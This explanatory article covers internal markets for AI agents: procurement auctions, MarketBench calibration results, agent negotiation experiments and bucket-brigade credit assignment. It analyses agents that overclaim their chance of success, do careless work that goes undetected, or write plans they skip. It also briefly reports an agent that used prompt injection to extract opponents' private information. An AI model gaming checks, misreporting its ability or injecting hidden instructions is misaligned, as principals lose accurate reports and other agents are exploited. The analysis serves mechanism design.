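# Internal markets for coordinating AI agents, and how they are gamed when quality is hard to verify

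## What an internal market for AI agents is

In an internal market, AI agents that all work for one owner coordinate by bidding for tasks, paying one another for intermediate work and making claims when that work turns out to be defective. An AI agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over several steps, such as searching, running code and writing. The more common arrangement uses an orchestrator, a central model or program that splits a task into parts, assigns each part to an agent and decides what happens when one fails. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), whose *MarketBench* benchmark tests how well language models can act as bidders, classify today's commercial coding agents as orchestrated systems.

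An orchestrator assigns jobs based on what it knows about its agents, while a market assigns them based on bids that reflect each agent's own estimate of a job's cost and chance of success. A system can combine the two, and even a pure internal market needs someone to write the rules and judge the work.

### The report example

A principal, meaning the person or organisation that wants the final result and funds the work, pays $1.00 for a correct research report. A wrong report is worth nothing. Three agents make the report in turn. A retriever finds the sources, at a cost of $0.10. An analyst works out what the sources establish, at a cost of $0.20 if it works carefully and $0.05 if it works carelessly. A writer turns the analysis into a report, at a cost of $0.10. The report is correct 90% of the time with a careful analyst and 50% of the time with a careless one.

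The expected surplus is the expected value of the report minus the cost of making it. With careful analysis, it is 0.9 × $1.00 − $0.40 = $0.50. With careless analysis, it is 0.5 × $1.00 − $0.25 = $0.25. Spending an extra $0.15 on analysis raises the report's expected value by $0.40, so the principal should always want the careful version. But the analyst may prefer the careless version. If it receives a flat $0.25 whatever it delivers, it makes a profit of $0.05 on a careful job and $0.20 on a careless one.

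### Why use prices at all

The classic argument for prices is that the knowledge needed for a good plan is scattered among many people. One of Hayek's examples in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers. Such knowledge concerns particular times and places, and statistics sent to a central planner omit it because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide. That person still needs to know how the decision fits with everyone else's, and prices convey this concisely. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has disappeared.

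Fradkin and Krishnan apply the argument to AI agents in a simple theoretical model. One agent is strong and expensive, the other weak and cheap, and each learns before bidding whether it can do the task. Agents are paid only if they succeed. The cheap agent therefore takes every task it can do, the expensive agent takes those that only it can do, and neither takes the rest.

Some invented figures give a feel for the gain. Let a finished task be worth $1.00. The strong agent costs $0.40 per attempt and can do 80% of tasks, the weak agent costs $0.10 and can do 50%, and success by one tells nothing about success by the other. Always using the strong agent yields $0.80 − $0.40 = $0.40 per task. Always using the weak one yields $0.50 − $0.10, again $0.40. Running both and keeping whichever result works yields $0.90 − $0.50, which is $0.40 once more. With bidding, the weak agent does half the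 tasks at a gain of $0.90 each, the strong agent does 80% of the other half at a gain of $0.60 each, and the average comes to $0.69. (How much of this the principal keeps depends on the payment rule.)

All of the improvement comes from what the agents know about the specific task, and the model makes the strong assumption that they know it perfectly. Fradkin and Krishnan think it is enough for an agent's estimate to add something to what the principal already knows. Bidding achieves little when the estimate adds nothing.

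One objection to an internal market is that a single owner can inspect all of its agents and doesn't need to ask them how they will perform. Fradkin and Krishnan give two replies. First, even when everyone knows how a model is built, nobody can fully predict how well it will do on a given task or how much computing it will use. Second, an agent is a bundle of model, tools and stored data, and it often belongs to someone other than the buyer. The second reply doesn't apply when one owner runs everything, so the case for an internal market depends on the first. Whether an agent can predict its own success better than its owner can is an empirical question, and an owner with records of thousands of past runs may well predict it better.

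Inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, not because relative wages have changed. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because using prices is costly. Traders have to discover the relevant prices and then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Over a longer period, a buyer often cannot specify in advance what it will want, so it makes sense to agree on limits and give directions later. On this account, a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market. Coase also noticed that firms can mix the two methods. A department store may allocate its floor space by order, or it may let its sections bid for the space, which is a small internal market.

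In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) applied Coase's reasoning to software. When programs and transactions are small, accounting and negotiation cost more than any gain from flexible choices. For medium-sized transactions, accounts can help a planner, but negotiation is still too expensive. Only large transactions justify both. A $1.00 report may not be large enough. If three candidates for each of the three jobs spend one cent apiece on reading the task and pricing it, they use up nine cents of a $0.50 surplus before any work starts.

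These costs may fall. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents might learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, and they expect this to shift the boundary between what firms make and what they buy. The shift need not be towards markets. Coase remarked in a footnote that an invention like the telephone lowers the cost of giving orders as well as the cost of trading, so its effect depends on which falls further. Language models look like another such invention, since they make it cheap both to bid for work and to direct it. Later sections cover the few experiments that directly compare markets with orchestrators.

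### Earlier versions in computing

Computer scientists used bidding to assign tasks long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a scheme in which a computer with a task to assign, called the manager, broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager awards the contract to a bidder, called the contractor, which may split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

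Smith's worked example was a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Managers and sensor nodes chose each other by exchanging messages. Managers selected contractors that gave them a good spread of locations and sensor types across their area, while sensor nodes selected the nearest manager. Bids listed positions and sensor types but no prices. Smith assumed that the machines were cooperating on a shared problem, so none could gain by claiming a sensor it did not have. That assumption fails when contractors act to protect their own earnings.

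Miller and Drexler called a software system that runs on market mechanisms "agoric", after the agora, the Greek marketplace. In their sketch, the owners of storage and processor time charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to whichever program it serves, and may add a royalty, so the final user pays for everything. A program passes a simple local test of adding value if its product sells for more than its inputs cost. The test is sound as long as the price reflects what the buyer got.

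In 1993, Michael Wellman introduced market-oriented programming, a more mathematical version of the idea. Fradkin and Krishnan describe it as setting up an artificial economy and using its competitive-equilibrium prices, at which supply matches demand, to compute an allocation. They add that such methods depend on agents that can price their own costs and constraints accurately. That was easier when agents traded interchangeable computing resources than it is when they trade pieces of analysis.

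### Play money and real money

Miller and Drexler observed that when the final user also owns the machines and the programs, the currency "simply circulates inside the system". Agents in an internal market can thus trade in credits that nobody could spend outside it. Fradkin and Krishnan built such a system, in which every task was worth 90 internal credits. Agents bid, but the operator assigned the tasks and paid the real cost of running the models. The two economists describe the result as market-like, not a real market.

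In an open market, the agents belong to different owners and the money is real. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for that setting. An agent compares the cost of doing a subtask itself with the price quoted by an outside agent, and adds allowances for delay, data transfer, integration and the risk of relying on an unfamiliar agent. The paper reports savings of 20.3% in a test on 240 tasks given to language models. The savings fell to 1.9% when the agents stopped trying some options at random, which suggests that comparing quoted prices saved little by itself.

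A market can also be partly insulated from the human economy. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call an agent economy permeable to the extent that it and the human economy can affect each other. They suggest a separate currency for agents as one way to stop a crisis from spreading, but grant that a completely sealed economy would be useless. The market in the report example is partly insulated too. The retriever and the analyst may pay each other in credits, but the principal spends real money on computing and wants a real report.

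The principal owns everything in an internal market, so it has powers that a buyer in an open market lacks. It can read the agents' logs, run a second copy of an agent, repeat a step with the same inputs and change the rules overnight. It can also enforce the rules more firmly because, as Miller and Drexler noted, a computer system can make a forbidden action impossible, whereas a legal system can only punish it afterwards. The principal can therefore easily collect a fine from an agent's account, but it is hard to know when a fine is due. Its powers help with this only as far as it can afford to use them. For example, paying a person to read the full log of a $1.00 report would cost more than the report is worth.

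### Why agents with one owner would game the market

Agents with the same owner can have conflicting interests even if they don't want money the way humans do. It is enough that something in the system favours agents with high earnings, which the owner can arrange in more than one way.

One is training. If earnings serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then whatever raised earnings during training becomes more common, including any trick that fooled the buyer. Selection has the same effect without training. Suppose the owner gives more work to the agents with the highest balances and retires those with the lowest. At the flat fee of $0.25, careless analysts build up balances four times as fast as careful ones and soon have most of the work, even though no agent has changed its behaviour or formed a plan. The owner may also simply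 instruct the agents to earn as much as they can.

In each case earnings are an imperfect proxy for good work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to an incomplete contract. A designer cannot specify a reward for every situation, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every contingency, so even if agents do optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Hadfield and Koh also describe an extreme model of selection by Ely and Szentes (2023), in which machines can produce goods for people or copies of themselves. When nobody can reliably tell the well-functioning machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. An owner who can delete agents is better placed than an economy that cannot, but both are vulnerable when buyers cannot tell good producers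 from bad.

It is less certain how strongly current language models pursue earnings without such pressure, though the argument from selection does not depend on this. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models choose much as a textbook maximiser would, and other work that casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences.

Prices in an internal market are useful only if earnings matter to the agents. Miller and Drexler, following Hayek, thought of prices mainly as guidance about what to do and had no wish "to make software sweat". An owner could in principle treat credits as bookkeeping, with no consequences for anyone, but then an agent would lose nothing by naming a price far from its true cost, and the bids would stop being informative. Once earnings matter, however, agents also have an incentive to look for ways to earn credits without doing good work.

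### What a buyer can see

How much room an agent has to do this depends on what its buyer can observe. A buyer of tin has little difficulty, because one lot is much like another and can be tested. Analysis varies from job to job, and the buyer discovers its various qualities at different times, if at all.

Some features of an agent's work, such as its price, length, format and number of sources, are visible before purchase. These are the easiest for a buyer to reward and for an agent to pad. Others appear only after use, as when the writer finds that a quotation does not match its source or that a calculation fails when repeated. Some defects are never discovered. If the retriever missed the one document that would have overturned the conclusion, and neither the analyst nor the principal knows it exists, the report will look as good as a correct one. Economists call a service a credence good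 when the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed or properly done.

Care is harder to observe than correctness. Suppose careful analysts work on 50 reports, of which 45 are correct, and careless analysts work on another 50, of which 25 are correct. Even if the principal could verify every report perfectly, 70 would pass, and 25 of those (36%) would rest on careless work.

A principal can pay to find some hidden defects. Having a second careful analyst check every job would cost another $0.20 and cut the expected surplus from $0.50 to $0.30, not counting any gain from the errors caught. That is $0.05 more than the principal gets from careless, unchecked work.

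## Auctioning a task to agents that must judge their own ability

A principal who cannot check every analysis can still try to pick a good analyst. One way is a procurement auction, in which one buyer invites several sellers to bid for a job and the lowest bid wins.

The principal announces what the analyst will receive, what it must deliver and by when, how the principal will judge the result, and what a failure will cost. Each candidate submits a price without seeing the others' prices, and the lowest bidder gets the job. The winner is paid its own bid in a first-price auction, or the lowest losing bid in a second-price auction. In the version used here, the principal pays only if the report is correct, and the analyst pays a $0.50 penalty if it is wrong.

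### The break-even bid

Let an analyst have cost c and probability p of success, and let k be the penalty. If it takes the job at a price b, it earns p × b − k × (1 − p) − c on average. Setting this to zero gives its break-even bid, the formula that Fradkin and Krishnan use in MarketBench:

b = (c + k × (1 − p)) / p

The careful analyst's break-even bid is ($0.20 + $0.50 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about $0.28. The careless analyst's is ($0.05 + $0.50 × 0.5) / 0.5, or $0.60. Careless work costs a quarter as much, but it fails so often that the analyst needs more than twice the price to break even.

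In a second-price auction, an agent does best to bid its break-even price, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid. A higher bid can only lose it profitable jobs, and a lower bid can only win it jobs that lose money. If the two analysts are the only bidders, the careful one wins, receives $0.60 for a correct report and makes an average profit of $0.29. If a second careful analyst enters, the price falls to $0.28, that profit disappears and the principal keeps the full surplus of $0.50.

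Without the penalty, the break-even bids would be $0.22 for the careful analyst and $0.10 for the careless one, so the careless analyst would win even if everyone bid honestly. An agent paid only for success bears its own costs when it fails, but not the principal's loss of a $1.00 report. In this example, the penalty must exceed about $0.14 for the careful analyst to bid lower.

This difficulty does not arise in Fradkin and Krishnan's model of a strong and a weak agent, because each agent knows before bidding whether it can do the task. The two economists prove that the auction then never does worse than a fixed rule, such as always hiring the strong agent or always running both. It does strictly better whenever the rule might pick the wrong agent, pay two agents for the same result or pay for an attempt that is bound to fail.

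The proof holds only if agents know for certain whether they will succeed. When they know only their probability of success, the lowest price may not come from the agent that creates the most value, as in the auction without a penalty.

### Overclaiming

If the careless analyst bids as though its chance of success were 90%, its bid drops to ($0.05 + $0.05) / 0.9 = $0.11, which beats the careful analyst's $0.28. Under the second-price rule, it will receive $0.28 for each report the principal accepts. If the principal catches every wrong report, the careless analyst loses about $0.16 per job on average, because half its reports earn $0.28, the other half cost it $0.50, and the work costs $0.05 each time. If the principal catches none, the analyst collects $0.28 every time and makes about $0.23 per job.

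The principal has bought careless work either way, and the expected surplus has fallen from $0.50 to $0.25. Who gets that surplus depends on whether the principal catches failures. If the retriever and the writer are paid only their costs, a principal that catches every failure keeps about $0.41, partly at the analyst's expense, while one that catches none keeps about $0.02.

A shrewd bidder therefore bases its bid on the probability that the principal will accept its work, which can be much higher than the probability that the work is correct. If both analysts bid their break-even prices on that basis, and the principal never rejects a correct report, the careful analyst bids lower only when the principal catches at least 51% of wrong reports. Below that rate, the careless analyst wins with a bid that correctly reflects its chance of acceptance.

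An agent can also overclaim by mistake. If it believes its 90% estimate, a second-price rule won't correct it, because the rule gives agents a reason to bid what they believe but doesn't help them form accurate beliefs. An auction even selects for this error, because among equally able bidders, the one that most overrates itself tends to ask for the least. Losing credits might discipline such a bidder if it learns from the losses or runs out of credits. Until then, the owner of the internal market bears the real losses.

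### What MarketBench found

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether models can estimate the two numbers used in the formula. They used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. Before any attempt, they asked six models to estimate their probability of solving the task in one try and the number of tokens (the small chunks of text by which providers measure and bill usage) they would use. They then compared these estimates with actual runs.

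The models' pass rates ranged only from 75% to 81%, but their average stated probabilities of passing ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was far too confident, and the three GPT models were underconfident.

Averages are a poor guide to single tasks, so Fradkin and Krishnan also computed Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. They compared each model with a naive forecaster that gives the same base rate for every task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat this baseline by 6% and 2%, and the other four models did worse than it.

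A simulated auction then turned each model's two answers into a break-even bid, with a $2 penalty for failure. It drew a hidden maximum price at random between $0 and $1 and gave the model the job at that price if its bid was lower. Each auction had only one bidder, so the models did not compete with each other.

| Model | Average stated chance | Pass rate | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
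|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The first three models in the table passed the same share of tasks, yet one won 85% of its auctions and another won 5%. Most of the difference comes from stated confidence, and some comes from forecast costs. With a $2 penalty and a maximum price of $1, a model can never win if its stated confidence is below two-thirds, and GPT-5.2's average was below that. A model with a stated confidence of 80.6% on every task would have bid about $0.48 before token costs and won roughly half the time.

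Gemini's profit is harder to interpret. It failed 19.4% of the tasks, and if it won those auctions as often as the others, penalties alone would have cost it about $0.33 per task. Its successes could have earned it at most about $0.40. A profit of $0.303 is possible only if Gemini bid much higher on the tasks it failed, and its poor Brier score gives no reason to think it did. The results are therefore better evidence that overconfident agents win auctions than that they make more money.

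The models also underestimated their token use, but the published figures conflict on by how much. The main text of the MarketBench paper gives a median ratio of forecast to actual tokens of 0.02, while a table in its appendix gives 0.19. *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a blog post by Fradkin and Krishnan, gives 0.2 overall and 0.02 for Gemini, but later uses 0.02 as the overall figure. The averages for the six models support the higher figure. Gemini's forecast was about 3% of its actual use, GPT-5.2-pro's was 67%, and the median of the six was about 23%. The typical attempt therefore probably used about five times as many tokens as the model expected, rather than the fifty times that a ratio of 0.02 would imply.

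Even a fivefold underestimate of costs would matter in the report example. A careful analyst that expected to spend $0.04, when the real cost was $0.20, would bid $0.10. If two such analysts competed, the winner would receive $0.10 for a correct report and lose about $0.16 per job, even though neither side was careless or dishonest.

### Showing agents their own record

As a simple remedy, Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model a short card before asking for a forecast. The card gave the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its usual over- or underconfidence, and how far it tended to underestimate its token use. When there was enough data, the card also included the model's record on tasks from the same project. The average stated probability rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual pass rate of 79.0%. Expected calibration error, which measures the typical gap between stated confidence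 and success rate, fell from 0.107 to 0.062.

The auctions barely changed. Average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, and the shortfall against perfect foresight narrowed only from $0.24 to $0.23. Fradkin explains that a bidder's estimates can be right on average and still be no help in assigning tasks. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and says "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the principal cannot use its bids to decide which tasks to give it. The card supplied averages that the owner, who wrote it, already had.

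The evidence comes from only one kind of task, on which success is unusually easy to verify, and from models that were recent in April 2026. Newer models may judge their own ability more accurately. Nobody had trained the tested models to forecast their own success, which Fradkin and Krishnan argue developers should do.

In the meantime they recommend a scoring auction, in which the principal weighs each price by its own estimate of the bidder's quality. That estimate could draw on the bidder's past calibration, its reputation on similar tasks and the share of its work that a third party has accepted. In the report example, a principal that has seen the careless analyst succeed half the time can use 50% in the formula instead of the claimed 90%. The $0.11 bid then counts as $0.60, and the careful analyst wins. But the more weight the principal gives to its own records, the closer it comes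 to being an orchestrator that asks for quotes. Another option is to penalize overconfidence. In their live trial of a bidding system, the penalty for failure rose with the bidder's stated confidence.

They also suggest that asking for a single price may be a mistake. Models often do better with a larger computing budget, so an agent could submit a list of its chances of success at different levels of spending. For example, it might offer a 50% chance for $0.05 of work or a 90% chance for $0.20. If success is worth $1, the principal could then see that the extra $0.15 buys $0.40 of expected value, which a single bid would not show.

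### Value lost in first-price auctions

The analysis so far has mostly assumed a second-price rule, which gives bidders no reason to misstate their break-even price. But bidders must trust whoever runs the auction, because the winner cannot check that the price it receives was the next bid. A second-price auction is also more vulnerable to bid rigging than a first-price auction. A first-price auction is simpler and easier to verify, but a winner that bids its break-even price earns nothing. Bidders therefore shade their bids, which in a procurement auction means asking for more than their break-even price.

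Shading by itself only transfers money from the principal to the agent. If the careful analyst expects its rival to ask for at least $0.60, it may ask for $0.55 instead of $0.28. It still gets the job, and the principal pays more for the same work. Shading reduces the surplus only when the better agent asks for too much and loses the job. If the careful analyst asks for $0.65 and the careless one for $0.62, the careless one wins, and the expected surplus drops from $0.50 to $0.25.

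*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies how much value can be lost this way. In its version of the auction, agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform and keeps whatever reward its answer earns. An agent's value for a prompt is therefore its expected reward minus its cost, and shading means bidding below that value. The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio of the value the market creates when every bidder plays its best strategy against the others to the value it would create if the best agent always won. Earlier work had shown that a first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%, for any pattern of values, and at least 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%, when the bidders' values are statistically independent.

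Trivedi and colleagues argue that markets for AI agents should do better than the worst case, mainly because of what they call a competitive floor. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at no less than some fraction α of the average best value, competition between them keeps the winning bid, and therefore the winner's value, above that floor. The market then recovers at least 63% of the value above the floor, which raises the overall guarantee from 63% to (1 − 1/e) + α/e, or 82% when α is one half.

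Sometimes a model will have no real competition, for example on an unusual request that only it handles well. The guarantee then depends on how many strong bidders there usually are. If two models reach 90% of the average best value on 90% of prompts, the guarantee falls back to 63%. It is 74% with four such models and 84% with sixteen. Close substitutes are common among language models, partly because developers train cheaper models to imitate their best ones.

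The guarantee also improves when the models' values are nearly independent. A hard prompt lowers every model's chance of success, so the models' values are correlated. But once every bidder has seen the prompt, the remaining uncertainty about one model's value may have little to do with the uncertainty about another's. In that case, the guarantee approaches 86.5%.

Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions to see how far actual losses fall short of these limits, using data on how 110 language models had answered more than 30,000 test questions. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, and 98.8% when they steered bidders towards bad outcomes. Sending each type of question to the model with the best record on that type achieved 89.4%, and using the single best model for everything achieved 78.1%.

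Losses were larger when competition was weak. In a market with one strong general model and three weak specialised ones, the winner bid 29% below its value on average, and the market lost 5.1% of the possible value. Replacing one weak model with a second strong one cut the loss to 0.8%. An owner can create such competition by entering its own model. In the report example, a principal that can run a careful analyst itself for $0.20 a job never needs to accept a bid above $0.28.

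Two features of the study limit what it implies for an internal market. Its guarantees assume that no agent bids more than the job is worth to it, but an overconfident agent does. The simulated models also didn't have to judge their own ability, because the researchers gave each one an estimate of its chance of success, computed from its results on the 16 most similar questions. An owner with the same records could have picked the best model for every question without an auction and scored 100% on the study's own measure. The simulation supports the claim that shading does little harm among well-informed bidders, but it leaves open whether bidders will know anything the owner doesn't.

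### Bidding with plans

If agents are bad at stating their chances of success, a buyer can ask them for plans instead. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki et al., 2026), agents of different sizes submit plans for a task, and the system scores the plans and uses the scores to decide which agent gets the work. Fradkin and Krishnan do not count this as a real market, because the agents never put a price on their own expected success and cost, and the rule gives them no particular reason to be truthful.

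This may be a reasonable trade for an internal market. A plan shows how the agent has understood this particular task, which the history card did not show. If an analyst proposes to compare two datasets that cover different years, the plan exposes the problem before the analyst spends anything on the task, which a bid of $0.11 would not have done.

But the buyer, rather than the bidder, must now predict from the plan whether the agent will succeed. Every losing candidate also uses tokens to write a plan that nobody will follow. The winner may not follow its plan either. The careless analyst can write "check each quotation against its source" as easily as the careful one can, and then skip the checking. If good plans win jobs, agents will get better at writing plans, whether or not their work improves.

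### Haggling instead of auctions

An auction needs several bidders, but many trades inside a system have only one possible seller. For example, a writing agent that wants an extra table from the agent that did the analysis cannot easily get it from another agent, so the two have to negotiate a price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an example of language models haggling. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had agents running its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting the employees. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

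Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was about $20, so each advantage came to some 12 or 13%. One broken folding bicycle went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did, to the same buyer. (Both price effects are statistically significant, but Anthropic notes that they may be too large if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.)

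The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed, and those with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, on what buyers paid, or on the prices sellers got after adjusting for their asking prices.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books for employees in six offices. The company re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that among 201 participants, an agent running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than one running on Haiku, while an agent told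 to be ruthless scored only 0.02 points higher than a cooperative one.

These scores depend on Claude's ranking of which books each person would like, based on a five-minute chat. Anthropic reports that this ranking agreed with the person's own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so an agent could bargain well for a book its owner didn't especially want. Anthropic concluded that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

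Both experiments had agents bargain for different people over goods that already existed, so neither measured pay for work inside one system. Project Deal is still relevant to such pay because the same bicycle sold for $27 more in one of two sales, though the seller's agent had added nothing to it. Suppose two careful analysts do equally good work, and one talks its buyers up from $0.28 to $0.35 per correct report. Its average profit rises from nothing to about $0.06 a job. If the owner relies on high balances to identify good analysts and gives those agents more work, the system will gradually fill with good negotiators instead.

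Conversation also lets agents attack one another. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analyzed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most successful agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led opponents to reveal private information. An analyst that learned a writer's maximum price this way could charge exactly that. A sealed auction is less vulnerable to this attack because a bid that consists of a single number has no room for hidden instructions.

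## Passing payment back along a chain of agents

An auction for the analysis fills only one of the three jobs in the report example. The principal learns whether the report is correct only after the retriever, the analyst and the writer have finished, and can't tell from the outcome how much each contributed. Computer scientists call this problem credit assignment. One solution is to let each agent buy the unfinished work from the agent before it, improve it and sell it to the next. The principal then pays only the last agent, and the prices along the way determine what the others earn.

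### The bucket brigade

John Holland introduced this kind of payment in 1985 under the name bucket brigade, as part of a learning method based on simple rules, or classifiers. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) describe how it works in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Each classifier has a condition and a message. When the messages on a shared list match its condition, it bids an amount that depends on its "strength", which serves as its money. The highest bidders post their own messages, and their bids go to the classifiers that had set up the conditions for them. If a message causes a useful action in the outside world, an outside critic adds to the strength of the classifiers active at that moment. A classifier that never earns this reward directly can still gain strength from the bids of those that do, if it sets up the conditions for them.

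Suppose the principal auctions the report task itself. A retriever buys it, finds the sources and sells the retrieved state, meaning the task plus the sources, to an analyst. The analyst sells the analysed state to a writer, who collects $1.00 if the report is correct. The highest bid wins here because the agents are buying something to resell, unlike in the procurement auctions described earlier, where the principal was buying a service and the lowest bid won.

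Each agent can work out what to pay by starting from the end of the chain:

- The writer expects 0.9 × $1.00 and spends $0.10, so the analysed state is worth $0.80 to it.
- The analyst can sell for up to $0.80 and spends $0.20 on careful work, so the retrieved state is worth $0.60 to it.
- The retriever can sell for up to $0.60 and spends $0.10, so the task is worth $0.50 to it.

The last figure equals the expected surplus of the whole chain. If competition pushes every bid up to its full value, the retriever pays the principal $0.50 for the task and the principal gets the entire surplus. If the agents bid less, they keep part of it. Nobody has to calculate how much each agent contributed, because each agent can bid using only its own cost and what the next agent will pay.

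This arrangement leaves the last agent with all the risk. A writer that pays the full $0.80 gains $0.10 on nine reports out of ten and loses $0.90 on the tenth. The analyst already has its money by the time the principal rejects a report, so its pay depends on what the writer expected of the analysis, not on whether the report was correct.

### The Hayek machine

Kwee and colleagues point out that Holland's system could generate money out of nothing, which may cause inflation. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes how later researchers fixed this. Jürgen Schmidhuber let agents choose their own bids and required the total amount of credit to stay constant. Eric Baum then added strict property rights, in a system he named the Hayek machine.

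*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which each agent is a small computer program with some wealth. At every step, each agent simulates running its program on the current state and produces a number that serves as an estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids that number or its entire wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any outside reward plus the next winning bid. Agents with enough wealth create mutated copies of themselves, supply them with starting capital and take a share of their profits, usually a tenth. All agents pay a small tax on the computing they use, and the system removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

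Baum's case for this design rests on three conditions: everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Suppose also that agents make only profitable trades, since those that accept losing trades go broke. Trades between agents cannot increase their total wealth, so a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the outside world pays to the system. For example, an analyst that would ruin the retrieved sources would have to outbid a good analyst to get them, and no writer would then pay much for the result. An owner can also refuse to sell by making the highest bid itself, which costs nothing because it pays itself.

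When one of these conditions fails, agents can profit while harming the system as a whole. In Holland's system, several classifiers are active at once and usually share the reward, so a classifier can gain just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action did damage. Agents can also exploit a market that creates money when they trade. Suppose the operator credited a seller with $0.80 while charging the buyer only $0.70. Two analysts could then sell the same draft back and forth without improving it, and together gain $0.10 with every sale.

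Baum and Durdanovic tested what happens without these protections. When they broke the conservation of money, the agents learned to exploit any way of creating money instead of solving the problems. When money drained out of the system too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In other runs, they chose the winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, so an owner could lose its property to a lower bidder. Those runs never solved problems with more than six blocks in Blocks World. In this puzzle, the agents must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, and they earn a reward only for a finished copy. With its rules intact, the Hayek machine solved almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most eight. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

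Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the machine and found these results hard to repeat, writing that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". When they supplied five agents already known to solve the puzzle, the system handled stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems. When it had to discover its own agents, it typically stopped improving at stacks of five. They had simplified parts of the design, so this was not an exact replication, but it suggests that sound property rights alone don't make such an economy learn reliably.

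### Second-price auctions and cloned agents

Baum's argument gives a reason why agents should not profit from harm, but it doesn't prove that their bids will settle on the best overall plan. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) knew of no such proof for any earlier system and supplied one for second-price auctions in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. They model the work as a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step decisions in which the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. Each agent can make one kind of change to the state.

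Suppose every agent bids the total reward that would follow, on average, if it acted now and the best agent acted at every later step. The highest bidder is then always the right one to act. The question is whether agents would want to bid this way. Leaving aside a discount for later rewards, the winner's profit in the system of Chang and colleagues is

profit = immediate reward + next winning bid − second-highest bid now.

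Under a second-price rule, an agent does best to bid what winning is worth to it, which here includes the resale price. If later agents bid correctly, the resale price is correct, and so is the current agent's bid. Chang and colleagues prove that correct bidding by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. This is weaker than the usual guarantee for a second-price auction, where honest bidding is best whatever the others do, because the value of winning here depends on later bids.

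The formula also violates Baum's rule about money, because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. Suppose one writer values the analysed state at $0.80 and another at $0.70. The first writer could bid $5.00 and still pay $0.70, while the analyst would receive $5.00. Analysts would then overpay for retrieved sources, and the error would spread back along the chain. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

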